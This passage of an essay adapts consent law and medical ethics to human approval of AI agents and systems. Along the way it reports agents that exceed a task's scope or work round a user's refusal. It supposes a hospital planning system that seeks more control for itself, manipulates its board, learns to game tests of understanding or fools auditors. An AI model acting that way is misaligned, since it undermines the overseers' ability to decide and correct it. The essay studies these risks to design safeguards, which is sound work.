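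The people with rules blocked the least overreach, about 40 percent, compared with 60 percent in the group that decided case by case and 54 percent in the group with the AI model. After adjustment, the gap between the rules and case-by-case approval was 20 points, with a confidence interval from 8 to 32. The gap between the rules and the AI model was 14.5 points, but it was no longer statistically reliable once Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. Most of the necessary actions went ahead in all three groups.

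Yan preregistered the study, which makes these comparisons more trustworthy than the ledger's. One weakness is that Yan assigned people to groups at random only at first, and later recruited extra people for the rules group alone. But the result was much the same among the people recruited before then.

The rules gave people so little protection because most of them only postponed the decision until the assistant asked. Participants chose "ask me first" for 114 of their 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "automatically" for 10. Of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead in this group, 15 ran automatically, and participants approved the other 133 when the assistant asked.

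People in the rules group were also more willing to say yes than people in the other groups. When the assistant asked to read private messages, 74 percent of those in the rules group who were asked allowed it, compared with 35 percent of people who decided case by case. The people most opposed may have chosen "never" and so not been asked, which would explain part of the gap. It would not explain why the rules group blocked less overall, because Yan counted automatic blocks too. Perhaps people who had just written rules felt that they had already done their checking, but Yan's study cannot show whether this is so.

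At least some people in the rules group seem to have said yes because of how they were asked. The groups faced the same seven actions, and there is little reason to think that people in the rules group cared less about their private messages. Many of these approvals may still not have been mistakes. A traveller is free to spend her money on a lounge pass she didn't ask for, and she may be glad of it.

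The participants could not tell that they were less well protected. All three groups reported feeling in control, with no reliable difference between them. An employer who asks approvers whether they feel in control of an AI system will therefore learn little about whether they are. The rules reduced the number of questions from 18 to about 11, but writing them took time, and the total time saved was too small to be certain of. The savings might grow over a longer period, since people would write the rules only once.

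Yan's participants left most decisions for later, but programmers who write rules for real agents tend to let the agent make most of them. Anthropic reports that in June 2026 about half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let commands run without a prompt. Five percent of users had allowed every command, and another 43 percent had allowed anything run through a language such as Python, which is nearly as permissive. Neither these users nor Yan's participants had considered the particular actions in advance.

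A rule written beforehand helps only if it determines what the agent may do and is narrow enough to do so correctly. In Yan's simulated day, "never" would have been the perfect rule for private information, because it would have blocked two overreach actions and nothing useful. Only 10 of the 35 participants chose it, and they could not have known which actions the agent would attempt. For deletions, the same rule would have blocked useful actions as well. Yan suggests showing people examples of the actions that each rule would send back to them, and offering narrower rules, such as permission to message one particular person.

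### What a yes or a no covers

A user who approves many similar requests may seem to have set a general rule, and some systems try to predict her future answers from her past ones. Salerno and colleagues advise against treating repeated approval as a preference, because practitioners told them that it often came from habit or haste. A system that learned from these approvals would treat a tired user's inattention as permission for future actions.

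The scope of a single approval can also be unclear. One of their interviewees gave an agent access to a whole workspace so that it could change one project, and it changed others too. The agent had stayed within its permissions but gone beyond the task. In medicine, the equivalent would be a surgeon also removing a patient's appendix when she had consented only to gallbladder surgery.

In *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI*, a report on a workshop of thirty experts, Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues (2026) argue that the usual idea of consent as a single event fits agents badly. In their example, an agent shares the user's address with a restaurant while trying to book a table. The booking fails and the agent moves on to another restaurant, but the first one still has the address. If the user withdraws her permission halfway through, other agents working on the task may continue anyway.

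Jenkins and colleagues expect that asking for consent to every step would fail as cookie banners have, because people would learn to dismiss the requests. Agents could instead ask only when they depart from what the user expects, though the researchers admit that nobody knows how large a departure should trigger a request. For highly sensitive decisions, they suggest that users might have to prove their identity, as they do when logging in to a bank. This would at least interrupt habitual clicking, though typing a password can also become a habit.

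Refusals raise a similar problem. A programmer told Salerno and colleagues that he had refused several requests from an agent, which then stopped asking and kept working. He felt it had found a way around what he had forbidden, and could not tell whether the new method respected his limits. Users often want an agent to look for another method, such as a way to finish a task without opening a confidential file. But a surgeon whose patient refuses an amputation may not remove the leg by a different technique. Salerno and colleagues want agents to let users say which kind of refusal they mean, so that someone who refuses access to her password file can also rule out every other way of getting her password.

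## From the cases to criteria for genuine approval

Almost everyone in the court cases had said yes or no in the usual way. John Doe signed a detailed form, Mrs O'Brien signed a mortgage and Donald Odorizzi resigned from his job. The table compares what was missing, or allegedly missing, in the main cases.

| Case | Who decided what | What was missing | Who had to prove it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
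| *Canterbury* | A patient accepted back surgery | Warning of a 1% risk of paralysis | The patient, but the doctor had to justify any deliberate silence | New trial, which the patient lost |
| *Montgomery* | A pregnant woman went ahead with a vaginal delivery | Warning of a 9–10% risk, and the option of a caesarean | The patient | £5.25 million in damages |
| *Moore* | A patient had his spleen removed | The doctor's research and financial interests | The patient | His claim could go ahead |
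| *Re C* | A patient refused an amputation | Nothing, because he had capacity | Anyone who said he lacked capacity | The court barred the amputation |
| *Re T* | A patient refused blood | Accurate information, and perhaps freedom from her mother's influence | Those who wanted to treat her, but doubts favoured saving her life | Doctors could give her blood |
| *Kaimowitz* | A detained patient accepted experimental brain surgery | Capacity, knowledge and voluntariness | Nobody had to prove a threat, because the ruling covered anyone in his position | He could not validly consent |
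| *Allcard* | A member of a religious sisterhood gave away her property | Independent advice | The Mother Superior, because of their relationship | The giver lost because she sued too late |
| *Etridge* | Wives guaranteed their husbands' debts | Freedom from the husbands' influence | The wife, until she showed trust and a transaction that called for explanation | A bank that skipped the required steps could lose its security |
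| *Odorizzi* | A teacher resigned | Rest, time and advice | The teacher | His claim could go ahead |
| *SCHUFA* | Lenders refused loans because of a score | A human decision that made a difference | The German court had to establish how lenders used the score | The score itself counted as an automated decision |

Patients who complain about missing information usually have to prove their case, whereas Miss Allcard did not have to prove that anyone had pressured her. Someone harmed by an AI-shaped decision has even less evidence than most patients. A man refused a loan, for example, was not there when the clerk read the AI system's recommendation, and he has no record of it. This is a good reason to put some of the burden of proof on the company that runs the system.

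The remedies also differ in how much they help. Damages could not cure Nadine Montgomery's son, but the Michigan judges ruled before anyone had operated on Doe, and a court can order a gift returned years later. Rules for approving AI systems should therefore apply before the system acts, or at least while people can still undo what it has done.

### The chooser's mind, the influencer's conduct and the setting

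Faden and Beauchamp judge consent by whether the chooser understood and was free of control, regardless of who was to blame if she wasn't. Other tests judge it by how the person seeking consent behaved. O'Neil (2018), in *Consent in Clinical Research*, explains the difference with two imaginary drug trials. In one, a researcher tells her subjects about side effects A and B, and no expert yet knows that the drug also has side effect C. In the other, she knows about C but doesn't mention it. Both groups of subjects know the same things, but only the second group's consent seems invalid, so the difference must lie in what the researcher did.

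Tests of conduct are good for deciding whom to blame but less good for deciding whether an approval protects anyone, because subjects in both trials can suffer side effect C. Similarly, a company may honestly not know that its system misreads some applicants' incomes. It has not wronged the bank clerk who relies on the system, but she will approve the same mistaken refusals that she would have approved if it had lied to her.

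Tests of conduct can also miss pressure from a third party. O'Neil describes prisoners who volunteer for an outside researcher's study because the guards have threatened to make life worse for anyone who refuses. Under one version of the test, their consent is voluntary as long as the researcher has not wronged them, though other versions would count the guards' threats. A court that examined the setting, as the court in *Kaimowitz* did, would see the problem.

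Xu and colleagues give another reason to examine the setting. They object to rules that protect listed groups of vulnerable people from emotionally engaging chatbots, because no list is ever complete and because someone can become vulnerable later, for example after a diagnosis or a divorce. They would look at the whole situation, including the person's condition, the topic, how the relationship is developing and the product's design. Approvers also change. A manager who normally questions an AI system's advice may stop doing so after a winter in which her hospital ran out of beds.

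Each kind of test needs different evidence. An interviewer can find out what an approver understood, and the company's records can show what information its system gave her. Pressure in the setting is easiest to see in statistics covering many approvers.

### Six criteria

The cases suggest six criteria for genuine approval. No court or regulator has adopted them as a set, and someone else could reasonably divide them differently.

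| Criterion | Main source |
|---|---|
| 1. The approver learns the material facts, the reasonable alternatives and whose aims the recommendation serves. | *Montgomery* on risks and alternatives, *McCulloch* on who may drop an alternative, *Moore* on the adviser's interests |
| 2. Someone tests whether she understands them. | Appelbaum's interviews with trial subjects, some of whom could recite facts that they did not apply to themselves |
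| 3. The decision is within her ability, and she has time to make it. | The Mental Capacity Act, and the reported 1.2 seconds per claim at Cigna |
| 4. If she places great trust in the system and the outcome calls for explanation, a reviewer presumes undue influence, and the system's operator must rebut the presumption. | *Etridge* |
| 5. She has advice from a source independent of the system. | *Allcard* |
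| 6. She can refuse, and can reverse her approval later, in practice as well as on paper. | *Kaimowitz* |

Understanding and ability are facts about the approver's mind. Disclosure and the presumption of undue influence mainly concern the conduct of the operator (the company that runs the system). Independent advice and the power to refuse are features of the setting.

The sources differ in legal weight. The House of Lords decided *Etridge*, while a county trial court decided *Kaimowitz*. The second criterion comes from research rather than a judgment, because courts have mostly asked what doctors said, not what patients understood.

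*Self++* (Piumsomboon, 2026) proposes three principles for AI assistants in extended reality, where glasses or a headset change what a person sees. Two of them are close to criteria on the list. Transparency means the user can see the assistant's intent, reasoning and uncertainty, and negotiability means she can accept, contest or override what it does. The third, adaptivity, requires the assistant's help to change as the user's skill grows, which suggests a useful addition to the list. A company could check whether its approvers have become better or worse at judging cases without the system after a year of using it.

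In *Knowledge Isn't Power*, Berzuk, Corcoran and colleagues (2025) apply informed consent to social robots, which use human-like or animal-like speech, expressions and gestures to get a social response. They doubt that information is enough, because people may be unable to resist such a robot even when they know how it works. They cite experiments in which one robot led people to pour orange juice over a plant, and another got people to help it for nearly 30 percent longer with a script suited to their cultural background. If knowledge does not protect people from this kind of influence, an approver needs a chance to get away from the system to think and seek advice.

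### A hospital board and its beds

To see how the criteria would work, suppose a 600-bed hospital has used an AI planning system for a year to forecast admissions and suggest how to divide beds between wards. The system now recommends that the board give it control of bed allocation for two years, and predicts that this would cut emergency patients' wait for a bed by a fifth. The board's nine members have a forty-page paper written by the system and twenty minutes to discuss it. They have followed 48 of the system's last 50 recommendations.

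The predicted fall in waiting times is material, and so is who will wait longer. If the system would free beds by postponing hip replacements, board members need to know how many and for how long. They also need to hear about reasonable alternatives, such as a six-month trial on four wards or keeping the system as an adviser. By analogy with *McCulloch*, an alternative should be left out only if people who know how to run a hospital would defend the omission. Because the recommendation would enlarge the role of the system that generated it, the board should also know whether the company earns more when its system controls the beds, and what results its engineers trained the system to achieve.

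To test understanding, the chair could ask each member to explain, without looking at the paper, what would happen on a January night when two patients need the last bed in intensive care. A member who thinks a doctor would decide, when the system would, has made much the same mistake as a trial subject who thinks his doctor will choose his drug. Someone outside the company should write the model answers.

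The members can judge whether shorter emergency waits are worth more postponed operations, but probably not whether the forecasts would hold up in an epidemic. Someone with the right training would have to examine that first, or the board could exclude epidemics from the system's control. In either case, twenty minutes is too short.

The 48 accepted recommendations show that the board trusts the system, although they may simply have been good. The two-year term needs explaining, because a hospital would normally try such a change for a few months first. Together, these facts should put the burden of proof on the company. It could produce everything its system told the board, tests of whether the system tends to recommend more control for itself, and evidence that the members had considered the idea before the system raised it. A health regulator or an auditor would have to judge this evidence,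 since the decision would be unlikely to reach a court in time.

For independent advice, the board could hire an analyst from another hospital. She should work from the admission records, not the system's summary of them, and the company should not choose or pay her.

The contract may allow the board to cancel at any time. But within a year, most of the staff who used to allocate the beds will have moved to other jobs, and cancelling would leave nobody who knows how to do the work. To keep cancellation possible, the hospital would have to retain some of these people and have them run the wards without the system for a week every few months. Control of the beds should also return to human managers unless the board votes to renew the system.

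On these facts, a vote for the two-year plan would be close to nominal approval. The members could genuinely approve a six-month trial on four wards once they had the missing information and the analyst's report. The two-year plan may still be a good one, and if the forecast is right, some emergency patients will wait longer during the trial than under the full plan. The reason to accept those longer waits is that the board has no good way yet of knowing whether the forecast is right.

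### Faking the signs of approval

Ramana Kumar's *Consent across power differentials* raises a problem for every criterion on the list. If one party has enough power over another, it can manipulate any sign that it is respecting the other's wishes, even without meaning to. Kumar's example is a babysitter who knows from experience what a child will notice, feel and ask for in different environments. By choosing the environment, the babysitter largely chooses what the child will want. Kumar asks how even a loving and scrupulous babysitter could give the child a meaningful choice.

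The same thing could happen to the hospital board without anyone planning it. If the company trains its system on which recommendations boards accept, the system may learn to write papers that boards accept, even when other papers would inform them better. It might time its proposal to take control for just after a bad winter because similar proposals had succeeded then. Board members who had learned everything they knew about the plan from the system's paper could pass a test of understanding and still have a distorted picture of it.

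This objection weakens some criteria more than others. What the members say they understand and want is the weakest evidence, because the system has had a year to influence it. The system has less influence over an analyst who has never read its papers, and less still over whether the hospital employs people who can allocate beds. Kumar himself stresses that respecting someone's wishes includes giving her recourse and room to change her mind and realize things she could not have anticipated. The more capable the system, the more a regulator should rely on independent advice and the power to reverse, and the less on the members' answers.

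Independent advice would also fail if the system could predict the analyst as well as it predicts the board. Kumar suggests that the only true solution may be to reduce the difference in power as far as possible and make decisions jointly, though he does not claim to have a complete answer. This is a reason for the hospital to limit what the system controls, whatever the board says it wants. If the system can allocate beds on only four wards, the harm it can do is limited even if it has misled all nine board members.

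### Counsel and manipulation

The presumption of undue influence seems to assume a difference between advising a board and manipulating it. In *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argues that nobody has found a principled way to distinguish the two, and that there may not be one. People's goals are not fixed, and even a true fact can change what someone wants.

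Byrnes thinks people identify manipulation by tracing an action back to someone's will. If Bob lies to a woman about what a button does and she presses it, they say Bob's will caused the press, not hers. Everyone's deepest wishes depend on biology and circumstances that others can affect, but this way of thinking treats a person's will as uncaused. The better someone can predict how a board will respond to each way of presenting a plan, the less sense it makes to ask which of the board's decisions are really its own. Byrnes adds that people tend to call influence "counsel" if they like it and "manipulation" if they don't.

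Byrnes considers several ways to repair the concept. One, suggested by Max Harms, another AI safety researcher, is to compare a person's values with what they would have been if the AI had done nothing, and penalize the AI for any difference. Harms admits that this would also discourage conversations that change people in ways they would welcome. A more attractive idea is to have the AI provide information without aiming at what the person ends up wanting. But Byrnes argues that an AI could not explain a new and difficult idea well unless it aimed to change what the listener believed, and that beliefs and desires are too entangled for it to affect only one.

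Some commenters on the post thought Byrnes had given up too much. One pointed out that deception can be described without a theory of free will, as one party giving another false beliefs that lead her to act in a way that serves the first party's aims. Another argued that influence counts as guidance when people consent to it, as they do in therapy. A third replied that clients who agree to coaching or therapy sometimes conclude afterwards that the coach or therapist manipulated them.

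English law has long managed without a principled line between acceptable and undue influence. In *Re T*, Lord Justice Staughton could define undue influence only as influence that the law regards as undue. Courts can still decide cases because lies and threats are usually easy to classify, and because rules such as those in *Etridge* determine who loses when a case is unclear. The hospital's regulator could similarly require the company to show that the board members had adequate reasons and weighed them independently, and treat the approval as invalid if the company could not. The regulator would then not need to decide whether the system had counselled or manipulated the board.

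This answer reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, because the regulator would still have to decide what counts as weighing reasons independently. But Byrnes is looking for a concept robust enough to serve as the goal of an AI more capable than any human. A regulator can use a rougher one, because she can hear both sides, change her mind and correct the rule when it produces a bad result.

### Deciding for other people

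The hospital board would decide what happens to thousands of patients, most of whom would never hear about the vote. If consent is a power over one's own affairs, it may seem the wrong model for the board's decision.

The closest medical practice is surrogate consent, in which someone else, such as a relative, decides for a patient who cannot. O'Neil notes that in ordinary care, a surrogate may almost never accept a net risk to the patient for the benefit of others. Donating a kidney is an exception. In research, however, parents may expose their children to minor risks to help other children. Few people object to this in practice, but O'Neil is puzzled by how a parent's consent could waive the child's own right. The board's position is harder to justify by consent than the parents', because the board has no personal tie to the patients it would keep waiting.

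Meeting the criteria therefore cannot turn the board's approval into consent on the patients' behalf. The board's authority to divide up beds comes from the law and the hospital's constitution, and would be the same if the board planned by hand. The criteria help show whether the members are exercising that authority or only putting their names to the system's decision.

The board's vote is not the patients' consent, so the patients need their own protection. A patient whose operation the system postpones should be able to appeal to a doctor who can reverse the decision. O'Neil describes a partial precedent in research, where a person who cannot give valid consent usually keeps a veto if she can exercise it, even after her surrogate has agreed.

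Approval can also affect what bystanders feel entitled to do. *Advance research directives* describes a theory on which a person's consent also changes her relations with third parties, so that an onlooker may no longer have a duty or a right to stop what she has permitted. At the hospital, a nurse who would once have stopped an unsafe transfer might conclude from the board's vote that she was no longer entitled to. The board should say explicitly that she may still stop it.

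### Approving what nobody can foresee

If the system moves 300 patients a day, a single vote by the board would cover about 219,000 moves over two years. The members could not consider even a small share of them in advance.

Pistilli and Trevelin (2025), in *Can AI be Consentful?*, argue that the usual idea of consent fails when the consequences of consenting are this open-ended. They are writing about people whose data companies use to train AI systems, not about approvers. Such a person cannot foresee what a system will produce from her data, a difficulty they call the scope problem. A voice actor who agrees to narrate audiobooks, for example, cannot assess everything a model might later generate in her voice, including hate speech or financial advice.

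The temporality problem is that this kind of consent has no clear end. A person's data still influences a trained model after she withdraws, and each new version moves further from what she agreed to. Pistilli and Trevelin also describe an autonomy trap, in which a person's free choice reduces her later freedom. People who share their financial histories, for instance, help build lending systems that may later deny them credit.

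The hospital would face all of these problems in some form. The members cannot foresee each move, the company will probably update the system within two years, and staff who no longer allocate beds will gradually lose the ability to do it. However, boards already approve open-ended arrangements whenever they appoint a chief executive. They set her goals and limits, require reports, and keep the power to dismiss her, without trying to list her future decisions.

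The board could give the system authority on similar terms. It might forbid the system to move anyone out of intensive care without a doctor's agreement or to postpone cancer surgery, and require a new vote after every major update. The members would then need to understand these limits and the worst that could happen within them, which is far easier than understanding 219,000 moves. A board can usually guess how an experienced chief executive will behave in an unfamiliar situation, but it may be unable to do so for the system. That is a reason to give the system narrower limits and a shorter term.

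Withdrawal is also easier for the board than for the voice actor. Removing one person's influence from a trained model is technically hard. Pistilli and Trevelin discuss methods for doing so, but these are difficult to apply to large models and cannot recall material that people have already generated and shared. The board can take back its beds, provided it has kept staff who can allocate them. (It can't undo the effects on patients whom the system has already kept waiting.)

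### Judging the transaction instead

In *The Fair Transaction Model of Informed Consent* (2011), Franklin Miller and Alan Wertheimer argue, against Faden and Beauchamp, that consent to research can be valid even if it falls short of autonomous authorization, provided that the researchers treated the subject fairly. Their main evidence is the therapeutic misconception. If valid consent required substantial understanding, much clinical research would go ahead without valid consent, and most people who hold Faden and Beauchamp's view are unwilling to accept that.

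An essay by the director of PRIM&R, an American research ethics organization, describes two of Miller and Wertheimer's examples. In one trial, researchers randomly assign patients to one of two standard treatments for depression with similar risks and benefits. The researchers explain the random assignment clearly, but some patients still believe that a doctor will choose the better treatment for them. Miller and Wertheimer think that turning them away would be disrespectful, because the patients have chosen freely and have little to lose. In the other trial, which compares an experimental drug with a placebo, the same misunderstanding does invalidate consent, because a patient who does not realize that she may get no active treatment has missed a serious disadvantage.

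Miller and Wertheimer are also concerned with fairness to researchers, who need to know in advance when they may rely on a subject's consent. O'Neil similarly argues that no explanation can guarantee that every subject understands it, so at some point responsibility for a mistake must pass from the researcher to the subject.

The director of PRIM&R objects that the level of risk should not decide how much it matters whether people know they are research subjects. She thinks respect for people requires concern about this even when the risks are low. Another possible reply draws on *The Idea of a "Standard View" of Informed Consent*, which holds that the basic meaning of informed consent is autonomous authorization. If that is right, Miller and Wertheimer have usefully described when it is fair to enrol someone who has not given informed consent, but they have not described what informed consent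 is.

Their model is well suited to disputes between the hospital and the company. Suppose the company disclosed everything, allowed plenty of time and answered every question, but the board members still wrongly believed that doctors would control intensive care. It would be unfair to let the hospital escape the contract or to make the company pay for the mistake. But the patients had no part in this transaction, and its fairness does not protect them if the board misunderstood what it was approving. For their sake, the approval should count as genuine only if the board members understood it.

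Every approval should follow the model in matching the effort spent on testing understanding to the harm a misunderstanding could do. A board that lets an AI system reorder printer paper does not need an independent analyst. *Fair Consent Transactions and Ethical Pluralism* suggests that this fair weighing may not need a new theory of consent, because it also follows from ethical pluralism, the view that several separate moral considerations matter. On either theory, the company and the board should agree in advance which AI-shaped decisions need all six criteria, so that nobody relaxes them when a recommendation looks attractive.

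### Outside checks or a goal for the system

A company could try training its system to obtain only genuine approval, but Byrnes gives a reason to doubt that this would be enough. He imagines a future AI that wants to follow social norms and avoid manipulating people, but also wants some particular outcome. It might gradually shift people's norms towards that outcome while classifying each step as helpful counsel. He points out that people who are good at influencing others tend to do the same. His argument is about a hypothetical AI with motives modelled on the human brain, and he declines to say whether it applies to language models.

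Some commenters were more hopeful. One suggested instructing an obedient AI not to influence people in ways they would consider manipulative, and to report borderline cases so they could decide. Another answered that an AI with other aims might learn to steer people away from asking the revealing question, or arrange its plans so that an honest answer sounded harmless. A third argued that any general intelligence has to divide problems into parts and stop the process working on one part from taking over the others. He concluded that some natural form of non-manipulation must therefore exist, but conceded that this argument does not show what it is.

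The criteria would make poor training goals for a simpler reason too. If the company rewarded its system whenever board members passed the test of understanding, the system could learn to coach them on the answers. Rewarding agreement from independent advisers could likewise teach the system to tailor its writing to them. The criteria are more useful as checks carried out by people the company does not control, with results the company does not use to train the system.

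Training still matters because some of the criteria depend on information that only the system or its operator can provide. An outside reviewer can't ask about an alternative that the system dropped unless the system recorded it. It is reasonable to train a system to report this information honestly and to check its reports against other records.

Outside checks cost money, and they can become as routine as the permission prompts that most of Anthropic's testers approved without noticing the danger. They also depend on reviewers the system cannot easily mislead. A competent auditor can probably tell whether a present-day planning system gave a hospital board a distorted picture. If a later system could predict and influence the auditor too, the most reliable remaining check would be whether the hospital could still run its wards with the system switched off.
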